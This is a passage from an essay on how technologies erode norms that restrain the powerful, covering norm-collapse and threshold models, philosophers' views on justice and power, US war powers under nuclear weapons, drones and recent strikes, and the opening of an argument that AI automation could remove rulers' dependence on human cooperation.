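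Losing the means to punish rule-breakers affects only some people at first. But once those people start breaking the rule openly, others see fewer people following it, and their empirical expectations (their beliefs about how many people follow the rule) fall.

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how much depends on expectations. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Someone who cares only about these payoffs always cheats, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently:

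1. Both cooperate.
2. Both cheat.
3. She cheats someone who cooperates.
4. She cooperates and the other person cheats her.

A person may cooperate if she expects others to cooperate and cheat if she expects them to cheat. When two people like this meet, mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what they expect of each other. A norm can therefore collapse when expectations change, even if everyone's values stay the same.

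A norm can survive even when nobody follows it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, mended their roofs at night so that neighbours could not offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone to avoid sharing the meat. Other researchers have disputed much of Turnbull's portrait, but the reasoning holds. People would not bother to avoid situations in which a rule applies unless they thought it still bound them. A norm that has stopped governing behaviour has therefore not necessarily disappeared, and it may recover once people expect others to follow it again.

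### Ten officials and an unlawful order

Norms that restrain rulers often depend on officials who will refuse an unlawful order if enough of their colleagues refuse too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when people have different thresholds, his term for how many others a person needs to see act first.

Suppose a minister tells ten officials to destroy ballots from districts that voted for the opposition. One official will refuse whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another has a threshold of 1, meaning she will refuse if at least one colleague has. A third will refuse if two have, and so on up to the last, who will refuse only if all nine others have. Each refusal prompts the next until all ten officials have refused. If the official whose threshold is 1 were replaced with one whose threshold is 2, the first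 official would still refuse, but nobody would be the second, and the other nine would destroy the ballots.

| Thresholds of the ten officials | Number who refuse |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6 between the top two rows, yet almost all the officials now obey instead of refusing. In the third row, the change comes later in the sequence, and refusals stop at five. The office in the bottom row is much safer because each threshold above 0 is one lower than in the top row. If any one official decides never to refuse, the other nine still will.

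The top row is fragile because each refusal is only just enough to trigger the next. But Granovetter found similar jumps with less contrived numbers. He modeled a crowd of 100 potential rioters whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, was just under 12.2, about six people rioted. When it was slightly higher, nearly everyone did, because a wider spread includes more people willing to riot early.

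A technology could raise an official's threshold by making it easier to identify and punish the first few people who refuse. It could also lower the threshold by letting officials learn privately what their colleagues intend, much as private messages helped the citizens in Cason and Mui's experiment. The model leaves out that real officials also talk, bargain and change their minds.

Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what a group does. In the second office, eight of the nine who obeyed would have refused if just one more colleague had. But each official sees the others obey and may well make the mistake of concluding that they accept such orders. When the next order arrives, each then expects less resistance and may need more reassurance before refusing. A failure to act together can thus weaken the norm.

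### When the wording no longer fits

In the 1920s, federal agents tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agents had not searched anything, because they had attached their wires without entering Olmstead's property. A 1934 statute restricted wiretapping, but the Court did not abandon this reasoning until 1967. Few Americans had decided that the police should be free to intrude on private life. The state gained this new power because the amendment was written when officers had to enter a house to learn what people said inside. The word "hostilities" in American war powers law raises a similar problem.

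People can also revise a concept to close such a gap. Once mechanical ventilators could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether they could take organs from it. The older rule that a donor of vital organs must be dead did not settle the question until people adopted the new concept of brain death, under which these patients counted as dead. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that technologies often change morality through concepts in this way.

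People may not know what a norm requires until they agree on the concepts it relies on. Philip Nickel, Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel argue that this uncertainty explains much of what makes new technology morally disruptive, using brain death, the contraceptive pill and early pregnancy tests as cases. The uncertainty matters especially for limits on power because, as in Weingast's model, citizens who disagree about what counts as a violation cannot resist together. A ruler who does something new may escape resistance even if every citizen supports the old limit, because some of them do not think he has crossed it.

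### When people stop believing the reason

In Beetham's account, legitimate power needs a justification that people's beliefs can support, so a rule can lose legitimacy when the reason for it stops applying. Before the First World War, opponents of votes for women in Britain often argued that law ultimately rests on physical force, and that only men should choose the government because men supplied that force. Industrial warfare made this harder to believe, because armies needed shells as well as soldiers, and hundreds of thousands of women were making the shells. In 1917 the former prime minister H. H. Asquith, a long-standing opponent, told the House of Commons that he had changed his mind, citing women's war work as a reason.

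The war weakened one argument for excluding women, but it did not determine which women would get the vote. The act of 1918 gave it only to women over 30 who met a property qualification, which left out many of the young women in the munitions factories. MPs did not want women to outnumber men among voters. The act also had other causes. Suffragists had been campaigning for decades, and MPs had to change the law anyway so that soldiers could vote.

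Contraception is a clearer case of a technology removing a reason for a norm. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective methods cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from about 85 per cent to under 5 per cent. This removed much of the practical case against sex outside marriage, and the taboo weakened even in countries where the dominant religion still condemns the practice. They add that births to unmarried parents unexpectedly rose as well, because more people were having sex outside marriage and some used no contraception or had it fail. The growing number of these births reduced the stigma attached to them.

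### How power fits among the other causes of moral change

Danaher and Sætra list six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. For each mechanism, the table gives an example and the most similar way of weakening a norm.

| What the technology changes | Example | How a norm may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators keep organs usable after brain death | Its wording does not cover the new option |
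| The costs of a decision | Contraception reduces the risk of pregnancy | Its reason no longer applies, or breaking it becomes cheaper |
| The relationships people can form | People befriend distant strangers or robots | Its wording does not cover the new relationship |
| What people in a relationship expect of each other | Phones and email make workers reachable at night | People stop expecting others to respect it |
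| The balance of power | Cameras help states watch citizens and citizens expose police abuse | Those who enforced it can no longer do so |
| How people see a situation | Ultrasound images show a fetus as a separate patient | People stop believing the reason for it |

The match is loose, since one technology can work in several of these ways at once. Still, only one of the six mechanisms starts from a change in power. Many norms change after a new invention for reasons unrelated to who became stronger, so a norm that weakened after a technology arrived is by itself poor evidence for premise 3. The mechanisms can also create or strengthen norms. For example, Danaher and Sætra suggest that when citizens can film officials, this may create a new duty for officials to be open about what they do.

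### Whether the powerful still have a duty to comply

Danaher and Sætra write about what people believe and do, and take no position on whether right and wrong themselves change. Premise 3 likewise needs to distinguish between a norm losing force, meaning that powerful people can ignore it without consequences, and losing validity, meaning that they no longer have any duty to follow it. Most people would say that a robber who cannot be caught still has a duty not to rob. But one tradition in philosophy ties the duties of justice so closely to the balance of power that if the balance disappeared, the duties could too.

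In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and they could own property only as long as we allowed it. He writes that between such unequal parties the restraints of justice, "being totally useless, would never have place".

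Hume starts from the claim that rules of justice get their authority from being useful to the public. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. In a famine or a shipwreck, keeping to the rules of property could kill people. Hume says the obligation itself lapses in both situations. He then treats the case of the weak creatures as another in which justice has no use, because no "inconvenience" ever results from overriding them.

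Without rules, the strong suffer no inconvenience, but the weaker creatures suffer plenty. A rota for sharing water can lapse without hurting anyone once water is plentiful. But when one group becomes too weak to resist another, its members need the protection of rules more than before, and only the strong can do without them. Hume can call the rules useless only if he excludes the weak from the public whose interests he counts, and his only reason for excluding them is that they are weak.

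Hume's examples add to the doubt. He says Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in this position, and that they then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans were wrong about how unequal the parties were. In his example, kindness also gave little protection once the stronger side believed it had nothing to fear. He adds that men in many countries have denied women property and, acting together, are physically strong enough to keep doing so, but that women usually break up this alliance by charm and persuasion.

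The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), reads the passage as setting a limit on inequality. In her view, justice exists only in a society whose members are roughly equal in their ability to make others feel their resentment. Brian Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), proposes treating Hume's theory as an account of when moral constraints work in practice. He thinks the theory, read that way, explains a great deal, including the massacre and enslavement of defeated peoples and the near-extermination of native populations in North America and Australia. But it doesn't imply that the victims had no claim to better treatment. This is a sensible way to use the theory, although Hume himself wrote that the obligation disappears.

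### Justice as a bargain

David Gauthier accepts a similar result in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that morality consists of the limits that self-interested people would rationally accept in return for the benefits of cooperation. Suppose a landowner would gain 5 a year by trading with his neighbours or 3 by robbing them. He has reason to accept a rule against robbery if they will refuse to trade with a robber. If he then buys a machine that does their work, so that trade is worth only 1 to him, robbery becomes the better choice and he no longer has a reason to respect his neighbours, even though they and their needs have not changed.

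Gauthier does forbid people to improve their position by making others worse off, even before they have agreed on anything. But the only reason he can give a self-interested person to obey this rule is that it makes cooperation possible, so it doesn't protect people whose cooperation is worth too little. He hopes that people who cooperate will come to care about one another. This could keep the landowner honest for a while after he buys the machine, but nothing in the theory requires it.

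John Rawls also starts partly from Hume. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he says that questions of justice normally arise among people whose powers are roughly equal, so that no one can dominate the rest. But his principles come from an imagined agreement between people who do not know their own talents or social position, and so cannot use superior strength to get better terms. He also says that anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice is entitled to justice. Under these parts of his theory, people who become stronger through a technology gain no reason to demand new principles.

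Allen Buchanan criticised theories that base justice on reciprocity in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). One version says that we owe justice only to people who can help or harm us. A less selfish version says that we owe it to people who can contribute to a fair system of cooperation. Buchanan objected that both exclude people with severe disabilities, and argued that basic rights should depend on features of the person, such as needs, rather than on usefulness to others. He also pointed out that whether a person can contribute depends partly on the kind of cooperation a society has chosen. Someone who cannot learn to read may contribute fully in a farming village and very little in an economy based on paperwork. If a society changes its methods of production and then denies justice to the people it no longer needs, it is excluding them because of a change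 it chose to make.

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, defends reciprocity by distinguishing people who are unwilling to contribute from those who are unable to. Only refusal shows disrespect for the people who do their share, so only refusal should weaken a person's claim to a fair share. Some duties, such as the duty not to torture, do not depend on reciprocity. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through trust*, propose basing the social contract on trust instead of bargaining, so that it need not exclude people with little to offer in a bargain. On either view, people who lose their bargaining power because of a machine keep their claim to justice.

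### Power that nobody checks

Philip Pettit reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hume. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or an unwelcome order, but he is still unfree because this depends on the master's mood. He has reason to flatter the master and watch the master's temper. Pettit would say that Hume's weak creatures are dominated even if they are treated gently all their lives, whereas Hume would find no injustice in their position. On Pettit's view, people who lose the ability to resist gain a stronger claim to checks on the powerful.

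Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power reduces freedom only because it makes interference more likely or forces people to behave cautiously. Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that any large enough group of citizens could overpower the rest if its members organised, so everyone would seem to be permanently dominated by groups that do not yet exist. Pettit can answer that an unorganised crowd is not an agent and cannot decide to do anything. However, this makes domination depend partly on how easily people can organise, which communication technology changes.

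These objections are serious for Pettit's general theory of freedom, but premise 3 depends on only a small part of it. People can reasonably ask what stops a pump owner from cutting off their water, even if he has never done so. If he answers that he is a decent man, that may be true, but it gives them no protection.

The philosophical dispute therefore does not support a version of premise 3 in which people lose their rights when they lose their power. That version follows from Gauthier's theory and from a literal reading of Hume, both of which imply that sufficiently weak people have no claim to justice. Some rules do lose their validity when conditions change, as a water rota does when water is no longer scarce, but this is because nobody needs the rule any more, including the people it protected.

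### Norms that outlast power, and norms that should not

Constitutional monarchy is a difficult case for premise 3, because formal rights can survive for centuries after the power behind them has gone. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, although none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. These rights seem to survive because monarchs do not use them. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused for reasons of conscience to sign a law permitting abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and enacted the law without him, and parliament restored him to the throne less than two days later. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he would not approve a law on euthanasia, and parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

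A right that its holder has only in name can also become useful to someone else. In 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks during the dispute over leaving the European Union. By convention she had to agree, so Johnson in effect held a royal power until the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful.

Norms of legitimate power can determine who has de facto power, as well as follow from it. When soldiers seized the Spanish parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. His order helped to defeat the coup because most commanders accepted that he had the right to give it. A theory in which power always comes first would leave out this effect.

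Other norms persist even though most people privately dislike them. Bicchieri gives the example of women who wear a veil because each believes that the others wear it out of religious conviction. If none of them says otherwise, every woman may think she is the only one with doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found something similar among about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands often decided whether their wives could work. About 87 per cent of the men privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told the true figure to a randomly chosen half of the men. In that half, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent in the other half.

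Here a change in expectations, with no prior shift in power, weakened a norm that gave one group power over another. Few people outside the group that benefited would call this a loss. The process that leads officials to stop refusing unlawful orders can also end a custom that nobody wanted, so the weakening of a norm is not necessarily something to regret.

Power can also move without damaging legitimacy. Danaher and Sætra describe the sociologist Stephen Barley's research on American car dealers. Before about 2000, customers knew little about prices and had trouble leaving a showroom without buying, and salespeople often lied to them. Once customers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone, salespeople became more honest. The customers' new power helped enforce a norm of fair dealing that people already accepted. Elections are a more common example. The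 losing government hands over the army, the treasury and the police under rules that both sides recognise.

These cases support a narrower premise, that a norm restrains powerful people less when a technology lets them do without those who used to enforce it, or act in ways its wording does not cover. The norm stays weaker until others find a new way to enforce it or agree on what it now requires. If many people see breaches go unanswered, they may also stop expecting compliance, and the norm can then collapse quickly. While the norm is weakened, it may still be valid, and most people may still believe in it. This can last for decades. For 39 years, for example, the US Supreme Court did not count a wiretap as a search.

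## Nuclear weapons, drones and the rule that legislatures authorise war

A similar gap has opened in the wording of the rule that a US president may not go to war alone. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and bars it from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Article II makes the president commander in chief. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, but the drafters changed the word to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

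For more than a century the rule also had practical support, because presidents did not have an army big enough for a large war. In 1846 James Polk sent soldiers into territory that Mexico also claimed. After a clash there he went to Congress, which declared war and authorised 50,000 volunteers and $10 million. When Congress declared war on Germany in April 1917, the regular army had fewer than 130,000 men, and building a force of about four million by the end of 1918 required a conscription law. For smaller operations, presidents often acted without Congress. They sent marines to Haiti, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic without a declaration of war, because the forces they already had were enough. Presidents asked Congress when they needed something that only Congress could supply, which fits premise 1 well.

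### A decision measured in minutes

A nuclear missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. Congress could not meet, let alone debate, before either landed. The president would also not need new soldiers or money to respond, because American missiles are already built and their crews are on duty.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers may give their opinion but must then pass on the order. A separate *Defense Primer* (2026) from the same service describes an ageing network of perhaps 250 ground, space and airborne systems that supports this authority. The Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment, but the president's authority is the same. In outline, the response to an attack would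 run as follows:

1. Satellites and radar detect a launch, and officers judge whether it is real.
2. The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders, who explain the options.
3. The president chooses one and confirms his identity with a code from a card he carries.
4. A military command centre sends a short coded order to the crews.
5. The crews check the code and fire.

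A president who wanted to strike first could start at the second step, where he is not required to consult anyone. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether the order was illegal. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them all, so a launch could go ahead even if all six officers in the other three crews refused.

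Presidents got this authority before speed was a reason to give it to them. Harry Truman took control of further atomic bombings in August 1945, the day after the destruction of Nagasaki. Congress then gave presidents unsupervised authority over the bomb in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to a review in the London Review of Books. At the time, bombers took hours to reach a target and no other country had the weapon. One purpose of the arrangement was to keep the decision away from generals, so it began partly as a restraint. Long-range missiles arrived more than a decade later and made speed a reason to keep it.

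Short missile flight times justify only part of the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports the argument that US forces can survive a first attack, so no president has to launch on a warning. A president considering a first strike might have days or weeks to decide, so missile flight times would not prevent Congress from voting first. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law requiring a declaration of war before any first use, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents say the law would make American promises to defend allies less believable.

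### Scarry on consent, Wills on secrecy

Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, worries about how few people it takes to use a nuclear weapon, whereas Orwell worried about how few countries could afford one. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she starts from Thomas Hobbes's idea that people form a state to protect themselves from injury. She argues that to keep this bargain, a state must make it difficult for anyone to injure large numbers of people, which it does by requiring consent. *scarry thoughts* (Gregory, 2014) summarises her contrast between conventional war, which allows many levels of consent, and nuclear war, which allows none. Congress must vote before a conventional war, and soldiers, who can desert or mutiny, must then be willing to fight it. Scarry reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as protecting this second level by spreading military power across the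 population. A nuclear launch bypasses both levels. She concludes that nuclear weapons are "utterly incompatible with governance" (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, 2014) and that the country should abolish them.

Scarry overstates the role of consent in conventional war. A conscript who faces prison for refusing has not consented in any ordinary sense. Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a critical review, adds that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. Congress also funds the nuclear arsenal every year, at an estimated cost of $946 billion for 2025 to 2034 according to its budget office. Voters' representatives have therefore agreed to own the weapons, though not to fight a particular war. Still, even unwilling soldiers restrain a ruler who cannot fight without them. This weaker version of Scarry's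 argument does not depend on her theory of the social contract.

The historian Garry Wills makes the broader claim in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, became a model for the rest of government. The project spent about $2 billion while most members of Congress did not know what the money was for. After the war, presidents kept its system of secrecy and extended it to intelligence agencies and covert operations. Because the president had to be ready to order a nuclear strike at any moment, Americans also got used to treating the president as the country's commander in everything. Vice President Dick Cheney defended presidential power on these grounds in 2008, observing that a president could launch a nuclear attack and "doesn't have to check with anybody".

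The inference is poor, since a power to answer missiles within minutes does not imply a power to invade a country after months of planning. It is still good evidence that officials thought as Wills said they did. Coffey (2011) objects that Wills uses one thing to explain everything, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark from the 1780s that war by its nature strengthens the executive against the legislature. Perkovich's *Book Review* (2010) is milder. It accepts that the bomb created a constitutional problem, but argues that the end of the Cold War left room for a more deliberative way of controlling it.

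### The sixty-day limit

After President Nixon bombed Cambodia without its approval, the U.S. Congress tried to restore its role by passing the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over his veto. The resolution requires a president to report within 48 hours of sending forces "into hostilities" and to end the operation within 60 days of that report unless Congress authorises it. The president can take up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires them. The resolution also lets the two chambers order a withdrawal at any time through a measure that the president cannot veto. But in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision, and most lawyers now doubt that such an order binds the president.

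The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that drafted it chose the word because it seemed broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, lawyers for the State and Defense Departments gave Congress a narrower reading, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile ones. The difference mattered less when a country that bombed another usually lost pilots. With drones and long-range missiles, a country can attack for months without an exchange of fire, because its opponent cannot fire back.

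In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign against the government of Libya. President Obama let the War Powers Resolution's 60 days pass without authorisation from Congress. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because its mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. No Americans had died. Slate (2011) pointed out that drones affect three of these factors. They carry no crew, so there are fewer losses to provoke escalation, and their precision reduces the need for heavier force. Koh denied that his argument exempted drones from the law. He also cited one of the law's main sponsors, Senator Jacob Javits, who had accepted that "hostilities" was vague and left its application to the president.

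At the same hearing Fisher (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, rejected the administration's reading. He warned that, by its logic, a strong country could pulverise a weak one, even with nuclear weapons, without any hostilities taking place. This is a powerful objection to any test based mainly on danger to the attacker, although Koh's other three factors would exclude such an extreme case. Congress did not settle the matter. In June 2011 the House refused to authorise the operation by 295 votes to 123, and on the same day refused to cut off most of its funds by 238 to 180. Ten members sued, but a federal judge ruled that they lacked standing.

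The Trump administration went further in 2025. On 2 September it began striking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, killing people it said were smuggling drugs. Its report to Congress on the first strike made 3 November the deadline. Shortly before then, a senior official told reporters that the law covered only operations that put American personnel in danger. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025) reports the official's explanation that drones carried out most of the strikes and were launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone on board.

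This keeps only one of Koh's conditions, the one that remote weapons satisfy most easily. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* lists earlier strikes that presidents had reported as hostilities although they put few Americans at risk, including two of Trump's own on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The administration had also told Congress that it was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels. If "hostilities" is the broader term, as the House committee intended, there cannot be an armed conflict without hostilities.

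The strikes have continued long past the deadline. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that the military had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people by 1 December 2026. The Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025. The senior Democrats on four House committees introduced another resolution in September 2026. *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) describes it as a measure to end illegal strikes.

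### The war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, also without authorisation. This time the president conceded that there were hostilities. On 1 May, when the 60 days ran out, he told Congress that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. Yet American ships were still blockading Iranian ports, and one had fired on an Iranian vessel during the ceasefire. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) traces the president's argument to earlier presidents of both parties, who treated each round of fighting as a separate event with its own 60 days.

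In June both chambers voted to direct a withdrawal from the Iran war. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both had voted to direct a withdrawal since the 1973 law was passed. Trump resumed the bombing anyway. In July, days after four American troops had died in the Middle East, the House voted for withdrawal again, by 214 to 208 (Roll Call, *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House*, 2026). The Senate rejected similar measures that month and in September.

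A vote that can bind the president has to survive his veto. A president who had to ask for an army needed a majority in each chamber before he could fight, but one who already has an army can keep fighting until two-thirds of each chamber vote to stop him. He therefore needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives. In 2019 Congress passed a resolution to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed it and the Senate fell well short of overriding him. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, points out that they will not have the votes to override a veto either.

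Congress still has some of its old leverage, because long wars cost more than the military's existing budget can cover. Anderson reported in May that the administration was expected to request nearly $100 billion extra for Iran. In 1973 Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia by banning spending on it. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) recommends another such ban, along with a permanent law that would automatically cut off money for unauthorised offensive wars. Congress has less of this leverage over a campaign of drone strikes on small boats, which is much cheaper.

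As of May 2026, courts had dismissed every lawsuit to enforce the 60-day limit without ruling on whether a president had broken it. One obstacle is that a plaintiff must show a personal injury. During the Vietnam War, courts let soldiers who faced deployment sue. Anderson notes that such cases have since become rare, partly because professional soldiers fear for their careers in a way that conscripts did not. Remote weapons may further reduce the number of possible plaintiffs, since an operator at a distant base can hardly claim that the war endangers his life. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) describes a different kind of lawsuit, in which the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court in September 2026 to declare the Iran war unconstitutional.

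### Whether safer soldiers make force more popular

Many critics of drones assume that voters restrain presidents by turning against wars that kill their own country's troops. The political scientist John Mueller found some support for this in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). During the wars in Korea and Vietnam, public support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. But the wars were also getting longer and going badly, so casualties may not have caused the whole decline. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story.

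In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 56 per cent preferred to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. When the bomb would kill 2 million civilians, 48 per cent still preferred it, and nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president chose it. The results suggest that many people would accept enormous foreign losses to avoid American ones, but the experiment kept American deaths constant, so it cannot measure the effect of removing risk to troops.

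James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested drones more directly in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They concluded that drones affect Americans' willingness to support force, but in ways that depend on the details of the operation. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky (2011) found that people supported a hypothetical war less if it involved a draft. But when Adam Berinsky (2007) gave some Americans the correct number of US deaths in Iraq, it made no significant difference to their opinion of the war. He argued that people mostly follow the politicians they already trust.

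Even a large effect on opinion would explain only part of what presidents do. The Iran war was unpopular and expensive, and American troops were dying in the region, but the president kept fighting it.

### How much technology explains

In June 1950 Truman sent American troops to defend South Korea without asking Congress to declare war or otherwise authorise it. About 36,000 Americans died in the war. Truman, unlike Polk, had a large permanent force, with divisions already stationed in Japan. He still needed Congress to extend the draft and pay for the war, but he asked once soldiers were in combat, when refusing would have meant abandoning them. The war was public, and nobody had to decide within minutes whether a missile warning was real. Wills can reply that Korea came after the bomb and that presidents had already acquired new habits of command. The timing fits that explanation, but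 it fits one based on the Cold War and its standing army equally well.

The table shows whether Congress approved some of the main American operations since then.

| Operation | Main American forces | Did Congress authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Large ground army, partly drafted | No |
| Vietnam, 1964 | Large ground army, partly drafted | Yes |
| Panama, 1989 | About 27,000 troops, for a few weeks | No |
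| Kuwait and Iraq, 1991 | About 500,000 troops | Yes |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Piloted aircraft and missiles | No; the House tied 213 to 213 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Aircraft, then ground troops | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Large ground army | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | Aircraft, missiles and drones | No |
| Alleged drug boats, 2025 | Mostly drones | No |
| Iran, 2026 | Aircraft, missiles and warships | No; both chambers voted to end it |

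Since 1973, presidents have obtained a vote in Congress before every long ground war on this list, but before none of the campaigns fought only from the air and sea. This supports the view that presidents share responsibility when many Americans may die. However, the list is short, and presidents may ask for a vote only when they expect to win it. Kosovo also shows that a campaign can avoid combat deaths without relying on remote weapons, since NATO bombed for 78 days, mostly with piloted aircraft, and lost nobody in combat.

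Party loyalty explains much of the rest. In 2011 the House Republicans Bill Cassidy, Shelley Moore Capito and Tim Scott voted to make Obama end the Libya operation, while leading Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, defended him. All three Republicans later sat in the Senate majority that refused to end Trump's boat strikes. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How Congress Can Still Influence Trump's Iran War* likewise attributes Congress's failure to end the Iraq War to a degree of polarisation not present during Vietnam. Loyalty has limits, since both chambers voted against the Iran war in June 2026 while under Republican control. But a president can sustain a veto with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

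In Britain and France one person can order a nuclear launch. India assigns the decision to a political council under the prime minister, and Pakistan to a body of ministers and military chiefs. None of the four requires a vote in parliament, which suggests that nuclear weapons tend to exclude legislatures from the launch decision, though they do not require a single decision-maker. They have not excluded legislatures from decisions about other wars. Since 2008 the French constitution has required parliament's approval for any military operation that lasts more than four months. In 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining strikes on Syria, and the prime minister complied although the law did not oblige him to. The convention of seeking parliament's approval had developed in a country that had possessed nuclear weapons for half a century. It was fragile, however, and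 the next prime minister joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote.

Technology therefore explains nearly all of why Congress has no say in whether to answer incoming missiles, but much less of why it has no say in first use, which it could regulate now. In conventional wars, the permanent army and the veto weakened the rule more than any particular weapon did. Drones matter most in small, cheap campaigns like the boat strikes, where they removed the danger to Americans and let government lawyers base an argument on the absence of that danger. The rule has not disappeared. Anderson observes that presidents still make some effort to appear to comply with the 60-day limit, and Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, turned against the Iran war in April 2026 because the administration was about to exceed that limit.

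## Whether AI removes the need for human cooperation

The drones that struck boats in the Caribbean carried no crews, but the president still needed people to operate and repair them, choose their targets and pay for them. Earlier technologies also left rulers dependent on other people. Siege artillery made kings less dependent on local lords and more dependent on gunners and tax collectors, and railways made governments depend on millions of conscripts. A weaver who lost his trade to a power loom could still strike in another industry, serve in the army and pay taxes, so he kept some leverage over his rulers.

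The strongest argument for premise 4 is that AI could end this pattern. A system that could do most mental work, and control machines that do most physical work, might replace employees, clerks, police officers and soldiers within the same few years. People who lost their leverage in one role could then not regain it in another.

### Democracy between industrialization and automation

In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel described modern democracy as being in a valley between industrialization and widespread automation. Before industrialization, the rich mostly owned land, which a popular government could easily divide among farmers. Factories were harder to divide, and their owners could threaten to build elsewhere, so the rich had less to fear from voters after industrialization. They also gained from public schools, because industry needed educated workers. Refusing reform became riskier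 for them, because city crowds could gather quickly and unrest in one place could stop production in many others.

Garfinkel expected full automation to reverse these changes. Owners would gain nothing from educating people they did not employ, strikes would be useless, and machines could suppress protests. Many people would depend on welfare and might demand far more redistribution, giving owners a stronger reason to resist democracy.

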